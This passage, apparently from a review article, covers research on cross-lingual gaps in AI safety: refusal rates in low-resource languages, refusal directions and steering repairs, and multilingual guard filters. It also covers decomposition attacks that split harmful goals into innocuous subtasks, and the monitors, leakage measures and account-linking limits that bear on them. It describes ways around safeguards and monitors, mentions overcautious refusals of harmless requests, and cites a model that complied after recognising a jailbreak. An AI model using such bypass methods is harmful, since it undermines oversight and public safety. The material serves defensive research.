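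A gap near zero means only that a model is about equally safe in both groups of languages, so it could be unsafe in both. MultiJail has also been public since 2023, so some developers may have trained their models on it.

Most of Lee and colleagues' work compares English with Korean. Their main test used harmful requests wrapped in jailbreak tactics such as role play, which native speakers translated into Korean. Judges scored the answers from 0 to 100 for harmful content. On requests with no ties to a particular country, 12 of the 14 models gave less harmful answers in Korean, the opposite of the 2023 result. The average score was about 10 points lower in Korean.

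The researchers then removed the jailbreak tactics, leaving plain requests of one or two sentences. The average difference between the languages almost disappeared, but closed-source models complied 4.5 points less often in Korean than in English, while the five open models from outside Korea complied 6 points more often. Red-teamers had refined the original prompts against models in English, and translation probably removed some of the details that made them work. Translation can therefore weaken an attack as well as a safeguard, so a test that translates elaborate English jailbreaks may miss a weakness that a plain request would expose.

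Some of the extra caution in Korean was indiscriminate, since models also refused harmless requests more often, in some cases about twice as often. But when they did answer, 12 of the 14 models gave less harmful content in Korean, so overblocking can't explain the whole difference.

### Representing harm without refusing

Smaller open models can still have very large gaps in refusal rates between languages. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B in 23 languages. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten high-resource languages and 78.9% in the seven medium-resource ones. In the six low-resource languages, each of which makes up less than 0.1% of the collection,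 they refused 43.9%. Qwen did worst, falling from 85.6% in high-resource languages to 28.8% in low-resource ones. In Amharic, it refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its refusals there did not distinguish between the two.

There are two possible explanations for a missing refusal. The model's internal activity may contain no usable sign that the request is harmful, or it may contain one that doesn't lead to a refusal. Aziz and colleagues looked for such a sign with a method similar to a probe. Let h(x) be the list of values inside the model, at one chosen layer, when it reaches the last token of request x. The researchers averaged these lists over harmful requests to get μ_H and over harmless ones to get μ_N. The difference between the averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction v and a harmfulness score s:

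v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖, and s(x) = h(x) · v.

They computed the direction v from the high-resource languages alone. To check that it affected refusal, they removed it from the models' activity. The refusal rate for harmful requests in those languages fell to nearly zero in Qwen and to below 15% in the other two models.

They then used the same direction to score requests in the other languages. The chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one was above 0.85 in most languages, including some in which the models rarely refused. If the scores were useless, it would be 0.5. However, harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones.

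Suppose requests for the forbidden tea recipe score about 8 in English, harmless requests score about 2, and the model tends to refuse anything above 6. In Amharic, the scores might be 5 and 1. The scores still separate the two kinds of request, but the model answers both. Lowering the threshold to 3 for Amharic would solve the problem.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) similarly reports that harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili kept less than 10% of the English refusal signal in most of the combinations of language and model tested. It suggests that the models encode the concepts without passing them on to whatever produces refusals. This is compatible with Aziz and colleagues' results, since a very weak signal can still rank requests correctly.

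Larger models may have the same problem. Lee and colleagues examined cases in which a model refused one version of a request and answered another. In about a third of the cases with visible reasoning, the model identified the jailbreak tactic in its written reasoning but complied anyway. Another AI model labelled the cases, so the figure is approximate.

Aziz and colleagues tried to improve refusal in low-resource languages without retraining the models. They trained a small classifier on the models' internal activity in high-resource languages, then calibrated it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language. The system added v to the model's activity to push the model towards refusing when the classifier labelled a request harmful, and removed v when it labelled the request harmless.

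The average refusal rate for harmful requests in the six languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while the rate for harmless requests rose only from 9.9% to 12.7%. The examples were essential for Llama. Without them, the method made Llama worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, though Qwen and Gemma still improved.

This is a large gain from 64 examples per language, but 67.2% is still far below the 87.9% in high-resource languages. The causes of the remaining failures differed by model. In Gemma, 94% of them were harmful requests that the classifier had labelled harmless. In Qwen, the classifier had correctly flagged about two thirds of them, but the model still did not refuse after the push. A better threshold would therefore help Gemma much more than Qwen, so the paper's title slightly oversimplifies the problem.

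A developer making a repair like this should start from English or another language with good safety training, as Aziz and colleagues did. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), which covers Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, found that directions from such languages work broadly in other languages, but those from languages with very poor safety training did not reliably control refusals in any language.

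Aziz and colleagues also report that their repair preserved the models' general ability, but the models had little ability to lose in these languages. They scored between 23% and 35% on a four-option multiple-choice test, where guessing would score about 25%. Models this weak may neither refuse a harmful request nor give a useful answer.

### When the answer makes no sense

That was the usual outcome in a Somali test. In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) gave 100 harmful requests in English and in Somali to four open models, including the three that Aziz and colleagues tested. A judge model labeled each answer as a refusal, compliance or unclear, which meant incoherent, off-topic or in the wrong language. Dahir, a native speaker, checked a sample and agreed with the judge every time. He also gave the models 50 harmless requests in Somali and rated whether the answers were helpful.

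| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Complied in Somali | Unclear in Somali | Helpful on harmless Somali requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 7% | 12% | 81% | 2% |
| Aya 23 8B | 83% | 5% | 4% | 91% | 2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96% | 25% | 4% | 71% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 60% | 10% | 30% | 32% |

Dahir found that refusals fell by 40 to 93 percentage points from English to Somali, depending on the model. Of the 400 Somali answers, 303 were not refusals, but only 30 gave harmful help, compared with 21 in English. Only nine of those 30 were coherent passages mainly in Somali, all from Gemma. Aya complied more often in English than in Somali, although it had one of the largest falls in refusals.

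Gibberish is not a safeguard, though, because a model that can't write Somali today may learn to. This test can't show whether its unclear answers would then become refusals or competent help. Gemma, by far the best at Somali, refused more harmful requests than any other model but also gave all the coherent harmful answers.

A test in West African languages is harder to interpret. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, but about 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. Each language had only 14 requests, so one answer changes the rate by about seven percentage points. The English requests were also direct, while many of the others were framed as folklore, history or fiction, so the lower refusal rates may not be due to language alone.

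Faruna also identified refusals with a wording filter. His program looked for English phrases such as "I cannot" and treated answers of fewer than 20 words as likely refusals, so it could count a longer refusal written in Igala as compliance. He did find harmful answers in all four languages, so the weakness is real, but its size is very uncertain.

### Filters that judge form

Filters outside the model also have trouble across languages. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems (a word list, a toxicity classifier and three guard models) on statements in eleven languages that native speakers had written or checked. Some statements were hateful but contained no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. Others were harmless but looked hateful, such as a reply that quotes an insult to condemn it. A filter should be able to separate the two groups if it classifies statements by what they do,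 but should struggle if it classifies them by their form.

For each system and language, the researchers measured how well the system ranked hateful statements above harmless ones. They compared this with how accurately individual native speakers had labelled the same statements. The systems did reliably worse than the native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where native speakers had labelled 55% of the harmless statements hateful, which made their accuracy easier to match. In English, the word list scored 0.43, worse than chance, while the best guard scored 0.87 and the native speakers 0.99.

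Larger guards widened the gap between languages. In nine of the languages, the two larger guards averaged 0.81, compared with 0.65 for the small one. The larger guards scored between 0.54 and 0.59 in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters, hardly better than the small guard. Native speakers scored 0.86 and 0.92 on the same statements, so the task was possible. PolyGuard, one of the larger guards, flagged 69% of the harmless Arabic statements, the highest rate for any language, and missed more hateful statements in Arabic than in any other language except Hindi.

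The word list had Hindi entries only in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, so it flagged nothing in the Hindi test. Its false positive rate was zero, but it missed every hateful statement. An operator who measured only false positives would have thought it worked best for Hindi speakers.

Sabadin and colleagues argue that safety systems should look for harmful behaviour, such as asking a child to keep a secret, because the behaviour recurs in every language while the words change. Their experiments tested only whether existing systems fall short of native speakers, not whether a system built to recognise behaviour would do better or treat languages more evenly. The test sets needed to find that out don't yet exist for grooming, coercion or scams. The three authors disclose that two of them founded a company that develops systems of this kind and that the third advises it. They did not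 test the company's products.

The evidence that current systems judge mostly by form is weaker for the larger guards. A guard that scores 0.87 in English is clearly doing more than matching words, and it may fall short of native speakers because it understands less than they do. The guards' developers also designed them to judge requests to chatbots, not hate speech. But none of the eleven languages is low-resource, so the test probably understates the gaps between languages.

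### Why the results differ

The choice of models explains much of the disagreement between these studies, but it can't explain all of it. Lee, Aziz and Dahir all tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B and found very different gaps, shown here in percentage points.

| Model | Increase in unsafe answers in low-resource languages (Lee and colleagues) | Fall in refusals in low-resource languages (Aziz and colleagues) | Fall in refusals in Somali (Dahir) |
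|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.4 | 51.0 | 93 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.7 | 24.2 | 40 |

Using the refusal rate as the measure probably explains much of this. An incoherent answer lowers the refusal rate, but a careful judge shouldn't count it as unsafe. Aziz and colleagues counted refusals without separating incoherent answers from useful ones, so their figures can't show how much additional harmful help the models gave.

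The studies also group different languages as low-resource. Lee and colleagues include Bengali, which has more than 200 million speakers, while Aziz and colleagues include Khmer and Sinhala. Refusal rates vary by language even within one study, where Gemma refused 86% of harmful requests in Swahili and 55% in Burmese. Qwen refused only 23% in Swahili, so a language that is safe in one model may not be safe in another.

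Translation quality is harder to assess. Native speakers translated MultiJail, whereas Aziz and colleagues used Google Translate. They checked the translations by translating them back into English and comparing the meanings, which gave similarity scores of 88 to 94 out of 100 for harmful requests in the low-resource languages. That check can miss unnatural phrasing. But they also used harmful requests in Indonesian and related languages that native speakers had written or edited. The unmodified models refused only 6% to 16% of these, so bad machine translation can't be the only cause of low refusal rates. Some of these requests concern subtler local harms, which may also have made them harder to recognise.

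The results are most encouraging for leading models. Translating a plain request into Swahili or Bengali seems to help an attacker little against the OpenAI and Anthropic models that Lee and colleagues tested. Those results are weaker evidence about Igala and about requests that mix languages. For Igala, the only evidence here is Faruna's 14 requests. For mixed-language prompts, Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2025 test by Song and colleagues in which such prompts got past GPT-4's safeguards about 40% of the time, though GPT-4 is now an old model.

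An operator can also defend against harmful requests by translating each one into English and filtering the result, much as a filter might convert capitals to lowercase before checking a blocklist. According to a review by Lemofouet and colleagues, Bell and colleagues found in 2025 that translating first detected toxic text better than multilingual classifiers did in most low-resource languages. The method depends on the translator preserving the harmful meaning, and the review describes harms that change or disappear in translation.

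## Can a harmful goal be recognised once it is split into parts?

A reworded or translated request still contains the whole idea in one message, so a better judge of meaning could in principle find it. With *decomposition*, no single message contains the whole idea, because the user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless, collects the answers, and combines them somewhere else.

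Suppose Nadia's colleagues are planning a surprise party for her, and the office chatbot must not reveal it. On Monday she asks whether the large meeting room is free on Friday at four, and learns that it is booked. On Tuesday, in a new conversation, she asks who will be in on Friday, and the list includes Tom, who never works Fridays. On Wednesday she asks what the office has ordered from the bakery, and the chatbot mentions a cake for thirty people. None of these replies reveals the party on its own. Even a perfect judge of single messages would rightly allow all three, because other people need to book rooms and check orders. But together the replies give Nadia a good idea of what will happen on Friday.

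US secrecy rules let officials classify some compilations of unclassified documents for this reason. A chatbot can't restrict access to a compilation that exists only in Nadia's head.

### The parts and the plan

Glukhov and colleagues call requests of this kind *mosaic prompts*. They write a forbidden text w as

w = S({e₁, e₂, …, eₙ}),

where each e is a permitted piece and S is the structure that joins them. Their example is malicious software built from functions that each have ordinary uses. If the user asks for each piece in a separate conversation, the filter has neither the other pieces nor S. This defeats wording filters as well as meaning filters, because every piece really is permitted. Anyone can also keep dividing a text until the pieces are harmless. In the extreme case they are single letters, which any useful model must be able to print.

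The example of letters also shows the argument's main limit. A model that prints letters on request doesn't reveal a secret, because a user who knows which letters to ask for already knows it. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the user must know S and the right requests to make, and that the practical risk varies from case to case. Nadia could interpret the cake and the booking because she knew when her birthday was and what surprise parties involve. Some of the hazard is therefore in the plan, so a service that won't explain how the parts of a dangerous project fit together still withholds something important from a beginner, even one who could get every part.

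That protection weakens if the user can get the plan elsewhere, for instance from a less capable model running without safeguards. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) tested this with malicious scripts and manipulative messages. Weak models that had a leading model solve related, harmless tasks for them succeeded more often than either kind of model did alone.

Glukhov and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which the user needs no plan. Suppose a chatbot may reply only "yes" or "no". As in Twenty Questions, twenty replies can distinguish 2²⁰, or about a million, possibilities. With enough questions, a user could extract any secret. The researchers conclude that filtering answers alone is completely secure only if the filter allows just one possible reply. But an input check could catch these questions because each refers to the secret, unlike Nadia's questions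 about rooms and cakes.

### Measuring what a set of answers reveals

If no single answer is harmful, a test that scores answers one at a time will find nothing wrong. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, instead measure how much a whole set of answers changes what the user believes. If the user gives the correct forbidden conclusion a probability of p₀ before the conversations and p₁ after them, the *impermissible information leakage* is

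p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀).

Suppose Nadia thought a party was 10% likely on Monday and 90% likely by Wednesday. With natural logarithms, the leakage is 0.9 × log 9, or about 1.98. If her belief had risen from 0.1% to 0.9%, it would also have grown ninefold, but the leakage would be only about 0.02, because she would still think a party was very unlikely.

The researchers tried this on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry that a guard model had flagged. A small model split each question into parts, sent them to a larger model behind the same guard, and used the replies to choose an answer. In biology, the average leakage was 0.95 with one attacking model and 0.59 with another, compared with 0.43 and 0.28 for an established jailbreak method, which also triggered the guard more often.

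A service could try to limit leakage as well as measure it. If each answer leaks at most ε, k answers leak at most kε, plus a term for any dependence between the answers. Ignoring that term, an operator who wants twenty answers to leak no more than 1 in total must limit each to 0.05. Glukhov and colleagues show that a service can do this by randomly withholding some answers. If the worst possible answer would leak 0.5, the service can answer with probability 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1, so it must withhold nine answers in ten. Honest users then lose nine tenths of the value wherever the rule applies.

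They also prove a more general limit for any method that bounds leakage. A legitimate user can learn a lot only if what they want to know is different enough from what an attacker wants to know. The caterer who needs to know the size of Friday's cake wants the same fact as Nadia, so no rule based only on the answer can give it to the caterer and withhold it from Nadia.

This is a useful way to think about the problem, but nobody could run a general chatbot on it. The operator would have to estimate what every possible attacker already believes, then search a vast number of question sets for the most revealing one. Glukhov and colleagues took the approach from privacy research, where removing names from a dataset had failed to protect people because combinations of other facts still identified them. Researchers responded by adding carefully measured noise to the answers to queries about the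 data. Noise that does little harm to an average over thousands of people is much less acceptable to someone who needs one correct fact.

### How agents handle divided tasks

The most direct evidence on refusals comes from DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks for AI *agents*, models that can use tools such as databases, file stores and messaging systems. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) designed each task to need several dependent steps. Nearly half of the tasks involve financial crime or tampering with audit records. A language model then divided each task into three to nine subtasks, six on average.

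To check that the subtasks looked harmless, the researchers showed each subtask to three guard models without the original task or the neighbouring subtasks. The guards labelled between 96.5% and 97.3% of the subtasks benign. On a random sample of 150, a human reviewer agreed with each guard at least 94% of the time. The roughly 3% that were flagged matter because a filter can stop a task by blocking a single necessary subtask. If each of six subtasks had an independent 3% chance of being flagged, about 17% of tasks (1 − 0.97⁶) would contain at least one flagged subtask.

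The researchers gave seven agents each task whole, then as separate subtasks with the conversation history cleared in between. They counted a task as refused if the agent declined any part of it, and as successful only if the agent met every condition for completing it.

| Agents | Refused, whole task | Refused, divided task | Succeeded, whole task | Succeeded, divided task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
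| Six agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 | 88.3–96.4% | 5.5–16.6% | at most 2.8% | 42.7–68.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

When a divided task failed, it was usually because the agent made a mistake. Refusals accounted for at most 32% of failures. More capable agents may therefore succeed more often unless their safeguards also improve. However, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each succeeded less often than a smaller model from the same company, which Kothamasu and colleagues attribute to overthinking. A weak model with its refusal training removed attempted every undivided task but completed none, so the attacker did need the stronger agents.

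No monitor tracked these agents across conversations. Their work also accumulated in databases and files whose owner could inspect the result even if every instruction had passed. When the product is knowledge, only the attacker has such a record.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested decomposition, which splits a question into parts, on 50 biology questions that well-guarded models refused and weak open models got wrong. When asked directly, GPT-5 gave the expected answer to 1.3% of them, because it refused nearly all the rest. The best jailbreak raised this to 18.7%, and decomposition raised it to 50.6%. Jailbreaks did better than decomposition against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused less. Decomposition seems to help most against the models that refuse most, and it lowered accuracy on questions that a model would have answered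 anyway. The expected answers were those on which three strong models agreed, so some could be wrong.

Decomposition doesn't work on every model. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) gave nine models the parts of two harmful projects. On average, the models produced at least half of what the project required in 18.7% of attempts when the parts came in one message, 26% when they were spread over several turns of a conversation, and 37.4% when they were in separate sessions. But separating the parts made no meaningful difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4.

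### Pooling one user's requests

If single requests contain too little information, a service can examine a user's requests together. Researchers often evaluate monitors that do this by *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is no better than a coin toss).

Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of only 0.60 when Brown and colleagues tested it on single requests from divided questions. They then had a monitor keep each user's 30 most suspicious requests and judge them as a group. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, this raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. A guard trained on the same kind of attack improved much less, from 0.76 to 0.79.

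An attacker can hide harmful requests among harmless ones, but keeping the most suspicious requests helps the monitor find them. When Brown and colleagues set the monitor to catch 90% of the harm, between 13% and 19% of its flags were correct, even when only one request in 4,000 was harmful. Without the pooled history, almost none of the flags were correct when harmful requests were that rare. But the method works only if each harmful part looks slightly more suspicious than ordinary requests. If Nadia's questions were exactly those that her colleagues ask every day, the monitor would be no more likely to keep hers than theirs.

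Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, uses a checklist instead. Experts list the components of each dangerous project in advance, and a model checks the answers in each session for them. When an answer supplies a component, Magnet ticks it permanently, and it flags the user once enough of a project's list is ticked. If the project were a surprise party, the list might be a room, a cake, guests and a reason to keep quiet. Fifty harmless conversations would add no ticks, and asking about the cake five times would add only one.

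In the paper's tests, judging each session separately caught 44.6% of attacks, while Magnet caught 75%. A version of Magnet that keeps only the most suspicious messages caught 72%, so most of the gain came from pooling the history and little from the checklist. The checklist also covers only projects that the experts thought of, a weakness it shares with blocklists. The harmless half of the test consisted of ordinary chatbot conversations and failed attacks. A professional party planner, who collects every component each week for good reasons, would be much harder to classify correctly.

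### Flagging at the right moment

A monitor that can stop an agent has to decide both whether and when to stop it. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, built a set of about 6,200 transcripts to test this. Some contain decomposed tasks. Others contain *prompt injections*, which are harmful instructions that reach the agent inside something like an email. The rest are harmless or end in a refusal.

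For each harmful transcript, they define a *harm window* that opens with the first message in which the agent commits to doing anything harmful and closes with the action that carries out the overall goal. Suppose an office forbids surprise parties and someone has an agent organise one in small steps. The window might open when the agent agrees to order a cake with Nadia's name on it, and close when it sends invitations to everyone but her. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window. When the harmful goal was split into parts, the median window was ten messages long.

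The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations. One that read the whole conversation but judged only the agent's current action had an AUC of 0.95 on decomposition and 0.99 on injections. When it judged the whole conversation instead, it did about as well on decomposition but fell to 0.52 on injections, little better than chance.

The timing was much worse than the ranking. Monitors that judged actions flagged most of the harmful decompositions at some point, but raised the first flag inside the window in only 33% to 50% of them. Nearly all the other first flags came too early, often at preparatory steps. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best threshold after seeing the results. Choosing it beforehand lowered the in-window share by about 12 percentage points on average for the main monitoring model.

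An early flag is a much less serious failure than a late one, since it still prevents the harm. It may also reflect the labelling, because a language model marked where each window opened, and a second model chose exactly the same message in only 67.5% of a sample of 40. But the monitor may be reacting to an alarming subject rather than to anything the agent has done. Pramod and colleagues tested this with copies of the harmful transcripts in which the agent refuses at the point where it would first have done harm. Most monitor models still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies.

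In all these results, the monitor may flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts. Anthropic's finished exchange filter refused about 0.05% of live traffic, but that rate is per exchange, and a transcript contains many exchanges. If a transcript had twenty exchanges, each with a 0.05% chance of being flagged, about 1% of transcripts would contain a flag, a tenth of what the benchmark allows. At the 10% limit, a service with a million harmless transcripts a day could flag 100,000 of them. No operator could block that many users or have people read that many conversations.

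A 10% false-positive rate could be tolerable for the first stage of a cascade, which only selects cases for a more accurate check. To block on their own, these monitors would need a much higher threshold, and they would then miss more attacks. The benchmark is too small to measure how many more they would miss at a 0.05% false-positive rate, because it has about 525 harmless decomposition transcripts for evaluation and a single wrong flag is already 0.19% of them.

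### Requests that a service can't connect

All of these monitors need the parts of a task in a single history. A user can spread the parts over months, several accounts or several companies. A service that deletes its logs after thirty days can't connect a request in March with one in June, and no company has its competitors' logs. Isak and Dressman point out that an attacker could also send each part to whichever company's model is least likely to refuse it. If the attacker plans the project and assembles the answers with an open-weight model on their own computer, no service has any record of those steps.

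Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that a monitor cannot always tell whether separate accounts belong to the same person. Suppose three new accounts ask the office chatbot about the room, the staff list and the bakery. They may belong to three colleagues with unrelated reasons, or Nadia may have opened all three. The service's records are identical in both cases, so no model, however powerful, can tell from them which is true.

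The service can still refuse some of the requests, at a cost to honest users. If attackers get one attempt and their requests look just like everyone else's, the lowest success rate a defender can hold them to is

max(0, 1 − B/D),

where B is the expected number of honest requests that the service blocks and D is the number it would have to block to stop every attack. Suppose 50 colleagues ask about the room, 30 about the staff list and 10 about the bakery, and Nadia needs all three answers. The cheapest defence is to refuse the bakery question, so D is 10. Refusing it to everyone stops Nadia and inconveniences ten people. Refusing it to everyone on a coin toss inconveniences five on average and stops her half the time.

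A service can defend itself better if honest users ask from familiar accounts and the attacker has to use new ones, because it can be stricter with new accounts. That advantage disappears if the attacker can retry and learn which requests pass. Such an attacker will almost certainly succeed eventually, unless the service blocks one necessary part every time. In experiments with programming tasks, an attacker who learned in this way succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who didn't adapt.

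Sun and colleagues tested ten defences on 91 tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of code. They required each defence to block no more than 1% of those requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every defence either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks.

The researchers chose the 1% limit, and an operator might reasonably accept a higher one for a catastrophic hazard. A defender who knew exactly which code each request would provide could have stopped all 91 tasks by blocking 17.5% of the matching harmless requests. If such requests made up 1% of a service's traffic, the defender would block less than 0.2% of the total. But the people blocked would mostly be specialists, and the calculation works only if some necessary part has few legitimate users.

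Services can also make it harder to create many accounts. Brown and colleagues note that each new account takes effort and perhaps a new means of payment, and that switching between accounts can look unusual. They cite a 2025 espionage campaign in which the attackers split their work into plausible requests, but Anthropic still identified and banned their accounts. The theorem covers attackers who leave no trace linking their accounts, and many real attackers are less careful.

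### The cost of a longer memory

A service must store requests to connect them over months, and most of the records will be about people who have done nothing wrong. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes searching a user's past requests for a shared goal, and lists consent, retention and access to the records among the unsolved problems. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and quarrels. A system that can infer a hidden goal from a year of harmless questions could also infer that someone is pregnant or plans to leave their job.

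A checklist like Magnet's might reduce the exposure, since a service could in principle store the ticks and delete the conversations. But a user flagged because of old ticks would then have no text to show that the questions were innocent.

Keeping records of users' requests for longer also produces more false alarms. Suppose a project has five components, and each month an ordinary user has a 2% chance of asking about any given one. The chance that this user has asked about all five is (1 − 0.98¹²)⁵, or about 0.05%, after one year and (1 − 0.98⁶⁰)⁵, or about 17%, after five years, although the user's habits haven't changed. Deleting records after a few months would prevent most of these false alarms and limit what the service has to store, but a patient attacker could then avoid detection by spacing out requests. For most subjects that is probably a risk worth taking. Keeping records for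 years is easier to justify if the service does so only for the few projects that could kill large numbers of people, and only for components that ordinary users rarely ask about.
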